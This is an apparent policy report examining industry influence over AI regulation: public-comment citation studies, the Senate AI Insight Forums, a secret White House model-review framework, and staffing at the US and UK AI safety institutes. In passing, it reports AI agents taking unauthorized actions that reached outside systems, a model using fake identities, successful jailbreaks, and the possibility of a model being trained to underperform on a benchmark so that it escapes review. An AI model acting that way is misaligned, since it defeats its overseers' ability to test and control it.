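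The counting involved a lot of judgment. Two people read each article separately and chose exactly the same patterns for only 21 of the 100. They agreed on at least one pattern in another 44 and on none in the remaining 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Another pair of readers might have reached a total quite different from 249.

Some of the patterns are also poor evidence of control over policy. A company that breaks privacy law has not necessarily influenced anyone in government, and the story may have reached the news because a regulator or court took action against the company. Another pattern, "government adopting industry framing", assumes that officials got their views from companies. Leach's study of Senate hearings has the same problem.

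Birhane and colleagues say they do not measure the extent of capture or its effect on regulation. They still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, but their article counts cannot support that conclusion.

Their work is better evidence of specific events. They identified ten cases of the revolving door, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of them, officials owned a stake in a company while in office. The articles also contain the arguments that the interviewees had described in 2024, and Leach found some of the same ideas in the Senate. The three methods thus give similar accounts of what companies and their allies were saying, but none can show how many officials those companies and allies persuaded.

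### Flooding officials and withholding information

Nine of the 17 interviews in early 2024 touched on companies withholding information or releasing it selectively. Interviewees said that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, that companies would not disclose what was in their training data, and that some might answer official inquiries slowly or incompletely. Flooding officials with information came up only once, when a policy analyst mentioned the many comments that companies had sent to the National Institute of Standards and Technology about its guide to managing AI risks.

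Researchers can use public comments to check for flooding. When an American agency proposes a rule, it generally has to invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version. Agencies also ask for comments on broad questions before drafting anything. The documents for each proposal or request go into a file called a docket.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, selected 40 AI-related dockets from ten agencies. All 40 dockets had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report, and together they had drawn 13,698 comments. The team removed 10,452 comments that were under two pages long, most of them from individuals, along with near-identical letters from mass campaigns and any extra attachments, which left 2,664 comments. They used a language model to find the sources each comment cited and tested it against 101 documents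 they had marked up by hand.

Longer comments contain more citations, so the team used a statistical model that compares commenters as if their comments were the same length. The model also adjusts for organizations that comment repeatedly and for differences between dockets. It predicts about four citations in a comment of typical length from a business. The last column of this table shows that number multiplied by the ratio for each other group.

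| Commenter | Citations relative to business | Citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organization | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade group or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Compared with businesses, universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate, and civil society organizations at more than three times the rate. This is evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with technical literature, because their comments contained less of it than other people's. Most of the research in these dockets is in comments from outside the industry.

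Businesses did not cite their own work unusually often. More than half of the 779 commenters examined for self-citation cited their own organization's work at least once, and 38 organizations accounted for 55 percent of these citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade groups. This looks more like a core of active specialists than a corporate campaign, although self-citation doesn't mean that anyone in government acts on the work.

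The finding has limits even for public comments. Wagner was concerned about volume, and comparing comments at equal length leaves out the volume that comes from writing longer ones. Businesses filed 709 of the comments, more than any other group. The study also excluded extra attachments and mass campaigns, both of which can add to an agency's reading. Trade groups, which often speak for companies, cited about as much as universities and government bodies. They cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so companies may leave the heavier documentation to their associations.

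Some of the businesses were not labs, and the dockets covered AI in general. The most detailed model includes all 2,664 comments but lists only 26 dockets, so the material seems less varied than the figure of 40 suggests.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of information. A lab that describes unpublished tests of its own model may give an agency new information without citing anything. Tran and colleagues mention a survey in which 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. They also describe civil society groups as "honest brokers" who broaden the options before regulators, and businesses as "issue advocates" who narrow them. But they did not examine how commenters used their sources, and an advocacy group can cite thirty studies that all support one side.

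Public comments don't record private meetings, calls or dinners. A company that can reach an official directly has less reason to put its best evidence in a public file, so a comment with little evidence could come from a company with very little influence or a great deal of it.

They also do not show what the agencies finally did. Many of the dockets have produced no binding rule, and the team had no measure of how officials used the evidence. In earlier research on other subjects, Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules, and Alexander Love found that in 854 federal rules issued from 2017 to 2023, agencies changed nothing in the binding text about two-thirds of the times they cited a comment. A business comment cited four times may therefore have had more influence than a university comment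 cited ten times, or neither may have had much.

### What officials can learn without the companies

Officials depend on companies if they would know much less, or decide differently, without the companies' help. None of these studies provides direct evidence of this. Wei's interviews come closest, but only two interviewees were identified as current or former government staff, and both had worked in Congress. The others were describing officials from outside government.

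How much officials depend on companies probably varies with the kind of knowledge. They can get published research from many other sources, and that research is fairly current. About 42 percent of the research citations in the comments were to preprints, papers that had not yet gone through peer review. But universities cannot supply facts that only a company holds, such as what went into a model's training data or what the company's internal tests found, and even government testers depend on the labs for access to models.

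People who can interpret the evidence may be scarcer than the evidence itself. An executive at an American advocacy group compared AI in 2024 to nuclear energy in the 1950s, saying that few credible experts on AI policy were independent of the industry and likely to stay independent. Companies had also helped fund positions for technical staff in government. The former congressional staffer said that more technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. The new staff may have brought the industry's assumptions with them, or they may have recognized proposals that would not work.

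## Closed meetings: the Senate forums of 2023 and the White House framework of 2026

Most private meetings between companies and officials leave no record that researchers can use, but two sets are unusually well documented. In the autumn of 2023, four senators held nine private meetings on AI with executives, unions, academics and critics. In the summer of 2026, the White House wrote rules for reviewing new models before release, discussed them with a group of companies and kept them from everyone else.

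### The AI Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat and then the Senate majority leader, announced the AI Insight Forums in June 2023. He hosted them with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The first took place on September 13 and the last two on December 6. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) is a running record of the forums kept for Tech Policy Press, and it has lists of participants and interviews with many of them.

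The organizers gave two reasons for not relying on ordinary hearings. Schumer thought a format built around senators' questions would not work for so complicated a subject, and he wanted experts to talk to one another "while senators and our staffs and others just listen," VentureBeat reported. The other reason was candor. After the first forum, Schumer said the participants had talked "unvarnished," according to the Senate Democrats' transcript, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. He had asked them whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and everyone had raised a hand. Young promised that the forums would leave the committees in charge of any legislation.

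The organizers kept the press and public out of the first forum, and the senators who came could not ask questions. The later forums were also private, but participants described the discussions to reporters, several submitted written statements, and Schumer's office announced the topics. Outsiders therefore know a fair amount about what people said, though mostly from the speakers themselves. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser who attended the second forum, told VentureBeat beforehand that people can be more direct in private but that nobody can hold them to what they say.

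### Who had a seat

The table sorts the participants by the organization they represented, using VentureBeat's list for the first forum and Miller's for the other eight.

| Forum | Companies, investors and consultancies | Trade and professional bodies | Unions | Academics | Advocacy groups and think tanks | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opening session | 12 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 22 |
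| 2. Innovation | 8 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 21 |
| 3. Workforce | 4 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| 4. High-impact uses | 8 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 16 |
| 5. Elections | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 18 |
| 6. Privacy and liability | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 16 |
| 7. Transparency and copyright | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 19 |
| 8. Doomsday risks | 7 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 17 |
| 9. National security | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 21 |
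| All | 64 | 10 | 16 | 20 | 48 | 7 | 165 |

The total matches the 165 guests that Fortune (2023) reported, but four people attended twice, so there were 161 individuals. Some of the sorting is debatable. Eric Schmidt, for instance, counts as a company representative at the first forum because he is Google's former chief executive, but as the head of a think tank at the ninth.

Companies, investors and consultancies held 39 percent of the seats at the private forums, the largest share of any group but well short of a majority. Unions held 16 seats, while Leach's list of 21 witnesses at the Senate's public "Oversight of AI" hearings includes no one from a union. So the forums heard from a wider range of people than those hearings did.

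The labs had few seats, but seat counts don't show how many senators heard each participant. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sent nine people between them, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, was a tenth. Five of the ten, four chief executives and a cofounder of Anthropic, were at the first forum, which more than 60 senators attended. Only two senators besides the hosts attended any of the eighth forum, on catastrophic risks. Its participants included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone.

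### Objections to the format

Before the forums began, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, complained about private Senate briefings on AI. In a letter to Schumer in June 2023, it asked for public hearings and a public record of any risks senators had identified. Two days before the first forum, Senator Elizabeth Warren said it would let the industry lobby Congress "without anybody to push back against them", as Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* reported.

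Warren was wrong that nobody would push back. The 22 participants included the heads of the AFL-CIO labor federation, the American Federation of Teachers and the Writers Guild, as well as Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and Janet Murguía of UnidosUS. Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of social media companies, and two researchers known for work on AI's harms also attended. Warren's complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, because without a transcript voters cannot check whether an executive made the same argument to senators as in public.

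Some later forums were less balanced. Miller considered the ninth, on national security, perhaps the worst. Schumer gave the first few questions to Schmidt, and most of the technology executives asked for more government money. The only labor representative, Matthew Biggs, who leads a union of federal engineers and technical workers, objected to spending billions of dollars on something officials were not yet sure about. At the eighth forum, Schumer asked each participant to estimate the probability of doom from AI. Russell said afterward that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI.

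### What the forums led to

The day before the first forum, Axios (2023) predicted that any substantive work would happen in the committees. After the last one, Rounds said it was time for the committees to step in. On May 15, 2024, the four hosts published a roadmap for AI policy. They recommended that Congress work up to spending at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defense, a figure from a national commission that Schmidt had chaired. On most regulatory questions, they asked committees to consider legislation but did not offer a text. Several advocacy and research groups responded with a "shadow report" arguing that the roadmap favored the industry.

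The emphasis on spending suited the companies. According to Schumer, one participant in the first forum had asked for the same $32 billion, and research funding was a main theme for the companies at the second forum. But universities also stood to gain from research money, and at least one academic critic of the industry, Julia Stoyanovich of New York University, wanted Congress to fund more work on responsible AI. The companies' interest in spending is therefore poor evidence that they dictated the recommendation.

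Congress has still not passed a law regulating frontier models. That was a good result for any company that wanted to avoid regulation, but it frustrated the executives who had told senators they wanted rules. The forums gave a handful of executives better access to senators than almost anyone else gets, but produced no decisions for those executives to control.

### Executive Order 14409 and the framework

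The White House process of 2026 produced something closer to a decision. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, after abandoning an earlier draft in May. That draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, and officials had argued about the policy for weeks.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains how the order works. Agencies must develop a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and other cyber operations. The results help determine whether the model is a "covered frontier model", a term the order leaves undefined. A company that builds such a model may let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving "trusted partners", such as power grid operators, access ahead of the public. The order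 gave officials until August 1 to write a framework for these voluntary reviews, and it states that it creates no power to require a license.

The government and the companies discussed standards for new models during the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies about next steps, but there is no sign that any of those companies, or any outside group, saw the draft.

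On August 4, officials went over the framework at the White House with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that some smaller companies also attended, but others were not invited and did not know what was in the document. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, one person familiar with the briefing said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework.

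Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework exempts open models, which anyone can download, and covers closed models only if they are state of the art and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies take part in the review. During it, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs who uses it, and the company's employees have limited access.

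### Attempts to get the framework released

The White House did not plan to publish the framework, three people familiar with the discussions told Axios (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that often takes the government to court, filed a Freedom of Information Act request on August 7 and sued on September 1. It asked for the framework's text, the legal authority behind it, the names of the participants, and the terms on which companies could join GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for AI-related security flaws that the June order had called for. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the request was urgent because new models were already going through the secret process.

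Twenty-eight organizations made the same demand in a letter to Trump on September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. Companies had already discussed the framework with officials, and the organizations warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could distort the market and "enable regulatory capture". They also wanted Congress to have full access to the document while it considered its own bills. At least four of the organizations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and Public Knowledge, had sent people to Schumer's forums three years earlier.

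The administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy about the request in September, but on October 30 it declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It withheld all 60 pages of the 30 records covered by its letter.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes a seven-page framework dated July 31 and a seven-page draft of the executive order from May, which officials cited as the record on legal authority. The other 28 withheld records are messages in which the government told labs which trusted partners it had cleared to use a covered model early. The messages begin on June 25, so the government was approving early users more than a month before it finished the framework. It drew the names from confidential customer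 lists that companies had submitted, so companies seem to have proposed the early users, and officials decided which ones to accept.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal as of November 6, and no later report suggests the White House has published the framework.

### Security and the advantage to incumbents

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A company that knew the benchmark could train a model to do badly on it and so escape review, and an attacker could learn from it which abilities the government considers most dangerous. Hackers could learn from a list of trusted partners which organizations had unreleased models. The coalition accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework.

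But these reasons do not obviously apply to all seven pages. The June order classifies the benchmarking process but neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework. Within two days of the August meeting, the press had reported the length of the review, the exemption for open models and the rules on employees' access. Officials could have published those parts and blacked out the rest. Instead, they told Protect Democracy that they could not reasonably separate any part for release. A court may accept that claim, since judges tend to defer to the government on national security, but the public cannot yet verify it.

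Nolan reported that smaller companies fear customers will come to prefer models that have passed the government's review. A company close to the threshold might also have to plan a product launch without knowing whether the framework covers it. Its larger rivals know more, and three of them had a chance to change the framework's text.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. Many smaller developers have models too weak to qualify, and open models are exempt however capable they are, which spares their developers a delay of up to 30 days. Some companies that release open models told Nolan they did not know whether they could submit one if they wanted to. If the framework does not define "state of the art", the big labs may not know which models are covered either, and the officials who interpret the framework have the power to decide.

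### Who had the upper hand

Three labs could comment on a single draft of the White House framework, while their rivals and critics could not. This is stronger evidence of limited access than anything in the Senate forums. It is much weaker evidence that the labs controlled the result, because nobody has published the draft, the labs' comments and the final text side by side. The change from 90 days of mandatory testing to 30 days of voluntary review favored the companies, but it came before the three labs commented. The available accounts describe a dispute among officials and do not establish whether companies caused the change.

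In June, the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Forlini reported that this effectively took them off the market until the company had worked with officials to strengthen their security. If the labs ran a closed group that governed frontier AI, they should have been able to prevent this, or at least make it difficult for the government. Anthropic was one of the companies that commented on the framework that summer, so a lab could have privileged access and still need the administration's consent to sell its newest products.

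The episode also casts doubt on whether the framework is voluntary. Lawyers writing for Mondaq thought participation might become nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that declined could face national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Adam Conner went further in the title of an article for Lawfare, calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*). If they are right, the framework gives the White House considerable power over the labs, whatever its effect on their competitors.

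At least one congressional committee could see nuclear secrets, but none has a comparable role in reviewing frontier models. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a rival plan, told Nolan's newsletter that oversight belonged in a civilian agency where people could question it.

### Voluntary commitments in 2023 and 2026

In late September 2026 Trump met AI executives at the White House, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball describes its four points in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give the responsible staff enough authority to stop models from breaking into other systems. They also agreed to outside audits and to an independent committee of each board to review progress. The White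 House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

President Biden had made a similar bargain in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to voluntary commitments. Eight more, among them Nvidia, joined on September 12, the day before Schumer's first forum. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release and to tell users when content was AI-generated. Of the six companies that signed in 2026, all but xAI had also made commitments to Biden.

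Biden and Trump disagreed about much of AI policy, but both turned to unenforceable promises from many of the same companies. A closed subsystem could explain this continuity, but so could deadlock in Congress, because a president can get voluntary promises quickly without legislation. The continuity was also only partial, since Biden followed the promises with an executive order that Trump later rescinded. Critics can compare the companies' conduct with the 2023 commitments and the Joint Commitment because both are public, but they can't do the same with the review framework that the government actually uses, which is not.

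Trump justified the new agreement partly by saying that models were "very complex" and very hard for outsiders to get into. That seems to conflict with the June order, which assumes that government testers can learn something useful about a model in 30 days. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the developers were "moving together as one". One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues had considered this kind of united front the industry's most effective means of influence.

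The agreement left enforcement to the companies, which gave them good reason to like it. But Trump already opposed federal legislation and might have chosen self-regulation without their persuasion. Not every signatory got what it had been asking for, either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been the most prominent advocate of slowing the development of frontier models, and none of the four points that Duball describes limits the pace of development.

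## Staff and testing at government AI safety institutes

To check what a lab says about its own model, a government needs access to the model and staff who know how to test it. The labs control that access and employ many of the people with those skills. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Britain's AI Security Institute are small and deal repeatedly with the same few companies, so they are a likely place for a closed subsystem to form.

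### How the institutes get access to models

Neither the British nor the American institute can make a lab hand over a model. Eight AI companies agreed to testing before release at a summit in Britain in November 2023, Infosecurity Magazine reported, and the British institute has relied on voluntary access since. The American institute reached its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. In May 2026 it announced that it had renegotiated both and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement did not mention Meta.

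The testers get more access than paying customers would. NIST says labs often give them versions of models with reduced safeguards or none, which lets them measure what a model could do for someone who got past the usual safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities, and staff from other agencies can take part. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institutes documentation, unpublished tools and details of their safeguards in 2025. The testers found flaws in Anthropic's safeguards, which the company fixed.

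The institutes also help labs fix such flaws. The AI Security Institute says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that this work is meant to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers make their systems more secure. CAISI has a similar double role, because the commerce secretary has made it the industry's main point of contact in the federal government. The Atomic Energy Commission's double role proved unworkable, but the conflict is milder here because the public also benefits when a lab repairs its safeguards. Still, an institute that advises a company in confidence has less reason to tell the public what was wrong.

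NIST said in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agreements also cover models already on the market, so this figure is not a count of pre-deployment tests alone. In an account of its early work, the AI Security Institute reported "several pre-deployment tests" without giving a number.

Labs can legally refuse to take part in testing. In 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without letting the British institute test them first, and that Anthropic had not yet allowed pre-release tests either. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, called such testing a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Labs have since voluntarily given better access. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, still called in July 2026 for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release,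 according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, has defended the voluntary system but has not ruled out a law.

American labs have another reason to cooperate with testing. CAISI's parent department imposed the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models, so a lab that refused would risk antagonizing a department that can take its products off the market.

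The first American agreements did not provide for public reporting of results, as the Congressional Research Service points out. Days after announcing the three new agreements, the Commerce Department removed its web page about them without giving a reason, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*.

### Findings that embarrassed labs

Britain's AI Security Institute has several times published findings that a lab would dislike, which suggests that dependence on the labs has not made its testers timid. In 2024 it reported that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, worked on the publicly available models it had tested, though it did not name them.

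By 2026 the institute was naming the models it tested. In cybersecurity tests from July 25 to 28, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions in 122 test runs, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Some of the agents reached real systems outside the test, though the institute identified no real-world harm. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cited the institute's report that an Anthropic model had taken on "multiple fake identities". The report was also awkward for the institute, because its own test setup had let the agents reach outside systems.

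The labs did not obviously retaliate. In October the British government announced a separate laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic promised it up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The credits could be worth twice the £100 million in public money for the laboratory, which shows how far a government can come to rely on the companies.

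CAISI's best-known critical reports of the past two years have concerned Chinese models, including two evaluations of DeepSeek models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer weaknesses or reported them only in private. Either way, the British example shows that an institute can depend on voluntary access and still publish unwelcome findings about the companies that grant it.

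### Who moves between labs and government

Several senior people at the two institutes have worked for labs.

| Person | Government post | Connection with a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the American institute, 2024–2025 | Joined Anthropic after leaving |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety at the American institute from 2024 | Earlier led work on alignment at OpenAI |
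| Collin Burns | Director of CAISSI for four days in April 2026 | Earlier worked at OpenAI, then Anthropic |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer of the British institute until September 2026, then vice-chair | Earlier worked on governance at OpenAI |
| Geoffrey Irving | Joined the British institute in 2024 to lead research | Earlier worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind |

Kelly is the only one of the five who moved from government to a lab. When she left, Insurance Journal (2025) noted that she had overseen the agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Anthropic, which she later joined, received the same kind of agreement as its main rival. Nothing published suggests that she favored Anthropic, though a critic could say that she negotiated with her future employer.

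Other senior staff came from outside the frontier labs. In 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named the seven-member leadership team, which included Kelly. Christiano appears to be the only member who had worked at a frontier lab, and he had left OpenAI in 2021 to start a nonprofit. In September 2025 the British institute appointed an interim director from GCHQ, the country's communications intelligence agency. A year later, Leung gave up her full-time posts and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

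Christiano was one of seven leaders, or 14 percent. His share of the whole staff is harder to work out without an official headcount, but the budget roughly limits how many people the center can employ. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If each employee cost $250,000 in pay and overheads, $10 million would support 40 people, and Christiano would be 2.5 percent of them. Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff, which would mean over 120 people, and Leung and Irving together would be less than 2 percent of them.

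The true share of former lab employees could be much higher, because news reports and official announcements seldom cover junior researchers. People with lab experience have held some of the most important technical posts, but the known cases don't establish that they make up a large part of either institute.

The funding gap between the American and British institutes may soon grow. Transformer estimates CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. A House bill would raise its funding to $20 million. Some members wanted closer to $100 million, but a procedural rule stopped them from proposing it. Britain's October package gave its institute an extra £120 million.

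### Scarce expertise or shared assumptions

Institutes may hire from labs because few other people know how to test a frontier model. An executive whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 described a similar shortage of independent experts on AI policy. The American government has also struggled to keep its staff. When the Trump administration planned layoffs in February 2025, most of the American institute's employees were still on probation, which made them easy to dismiss, according to Fortune (2025). Lawfare reported plans to dismiss 497 probationary employees across NIST. An agency that repeatedly has to rebuild its staff cannot easily exclude the companies that employ most of the people it needs. The British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to exchange experts, but both already have too few, and exchanges do not increase the total.

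The other explanation, which is less favorable to the institutes, is that people who have worked at the same companies may share assumptions about what is dangerous and what counts as an adequate response. Those assumptions could influence policy even if every tester were honest and had no financial interest in a lab. Burns had given up Anthropic stock to join the government, which removed a financial conflict of interest but not any assumptions he had picked up at the company.

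Shared assumptions would be most likely to affect the choice of tests. In its first published exercise, the British institute tested models' cyber abilities, knowledge of chemistry and biology, safeguards and ability to act on their own. Labs' safety policies focus on much the same dangers. A labor economist or a civil rights lawyer might have started with jobs or discrimination. But intelligence and defense officials also worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the list could have come from them. The voluntary approach also tends to assume that a lab will release its model once it has fixed the worst flaws, because neither institute can block the release.

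The British findings of 2026 and the early criticism of nuclear power, much of which came from insiders, are evidence against the simplest version of this theory, in which former colleagues protect one another. Someone who has worked at a lab may know better than an outsider where its weak points are. A fairer test would give the same model to testers with and without lab experience and compare what they looked for, but no one appears to have published such a comparison.

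The two explanations can both be right. If expertise is scarce, officials will hire from labs, and those hires will bring whatever views they have in common. More money and better training would ease a shortage, but addressing shared assumptions would mean giving people from other fields a say in what the institutes test.

### CAISSI in 2026

Burns started work as director of CAISI on Monday, April 20, 2026, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, partly because he had worked at Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* account quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Anthropic had been fighting with the administration for months, and some senior officials had not known he would be selected. But the Commerce Department said it chose someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring process, as Mitchell reports in *Trump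 Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced him. Fall announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5. Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, gave the classified testing of models' cyber abilities to other agencies, led by the National Security Agency. A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

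Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected on June 26 in *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026). He asked the White House to let the center keep working alongside the security agencies and to allow publication where possible. He argued that the center, through its reports, helped American researchers and warned businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

During the pause, in July, CAISI and the British institute still published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. This fits the earlier pattern of American criticism of Chinese models, though the British institute may also have helped decide whether to publish the assessment.

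The administration imposed and then lifted the export controls on Anthropic's models. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, but Transformer concluded that the results had little influence on the decision. (Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports AI safety groups, which generally want a stronger institute.) The people who influenced the decision included White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, former White House AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributed the shutdown largely to personality clashes between the company and officials.

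The controls lasted about two weeks. Anthropic then said that CAISSI's researchers agreed its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", as Mitchell later reported. The administration was restricting the center's reports at the time, so the public learned of the center's findings from Anthropic, the company it had tested.

Fall resigned on July 20, about three months after he took over. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. NIST director Arvind Raman became acting head. On August 13, Representative Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask why the White House had removed both directors and why CAISI had stopped publishing (Khanna 2026). The claim that the White House forced Fall out conflicts with the department's account, and the public record does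 not show which is right.

On October 12 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. But a senior Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISSI, so the department had apparently already accepted some White House control.

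On November 8, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI still had no permanent director.

### Labs or the presidency

On this evidence, the presidency has much more control over CAISSI than any lab does. The president's staff removed one director, restricted what the center could publish and drew its senior officials closer to the White House. Anthropic could not protect a director who had worked at the company, and its models went off the market despite its cooperation with CAISSI. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, but as of November the center's regular funding was still $10 million a year.

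Companies may still benefit from that control, since the limits on publication could keep a lab's embarrassing test results from the public. Critics told ABC News that officials might tone down findings in deference to the industry, but no one has produced an example so far. The limits also stopped reports that American labs would probably have welcomed, including findings about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Supporters of the change think being closer to Trump could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money.

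Business leaders can also go straight to the White House. Several took part in the argument over Anthropic's models, and Ryan Baasch, an official at the National Economic Council, pressed for terms friendlier to industry. This gives some companies a route around CAISI, but it depends on which executives and advisers the president's staff will listen to at the time. In June, Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access.

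The labs keep one source of power over CAISSI, since they can stop handing over their models. Anthropic had the most reason to stop in June, just after the government shut down its newest products, but it went to technical meetings with Fall instead.

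## Who writes technical standards and codes of practice

Government testing institutes can find faults in a model, but they don't write the rules a lab must follow. In Europe, standards committees do some of that work. Private organizations run these committees, and companies supply most of the members. A technical standard is voluntary, but it can gain legal force when a law refers to it.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

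The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure, to manage risks and keep humans in control, among other things. It does not specify how much of each is enough. The European Commission asked two private standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that supply this detail. They gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee on AI that they had set up in 2021.

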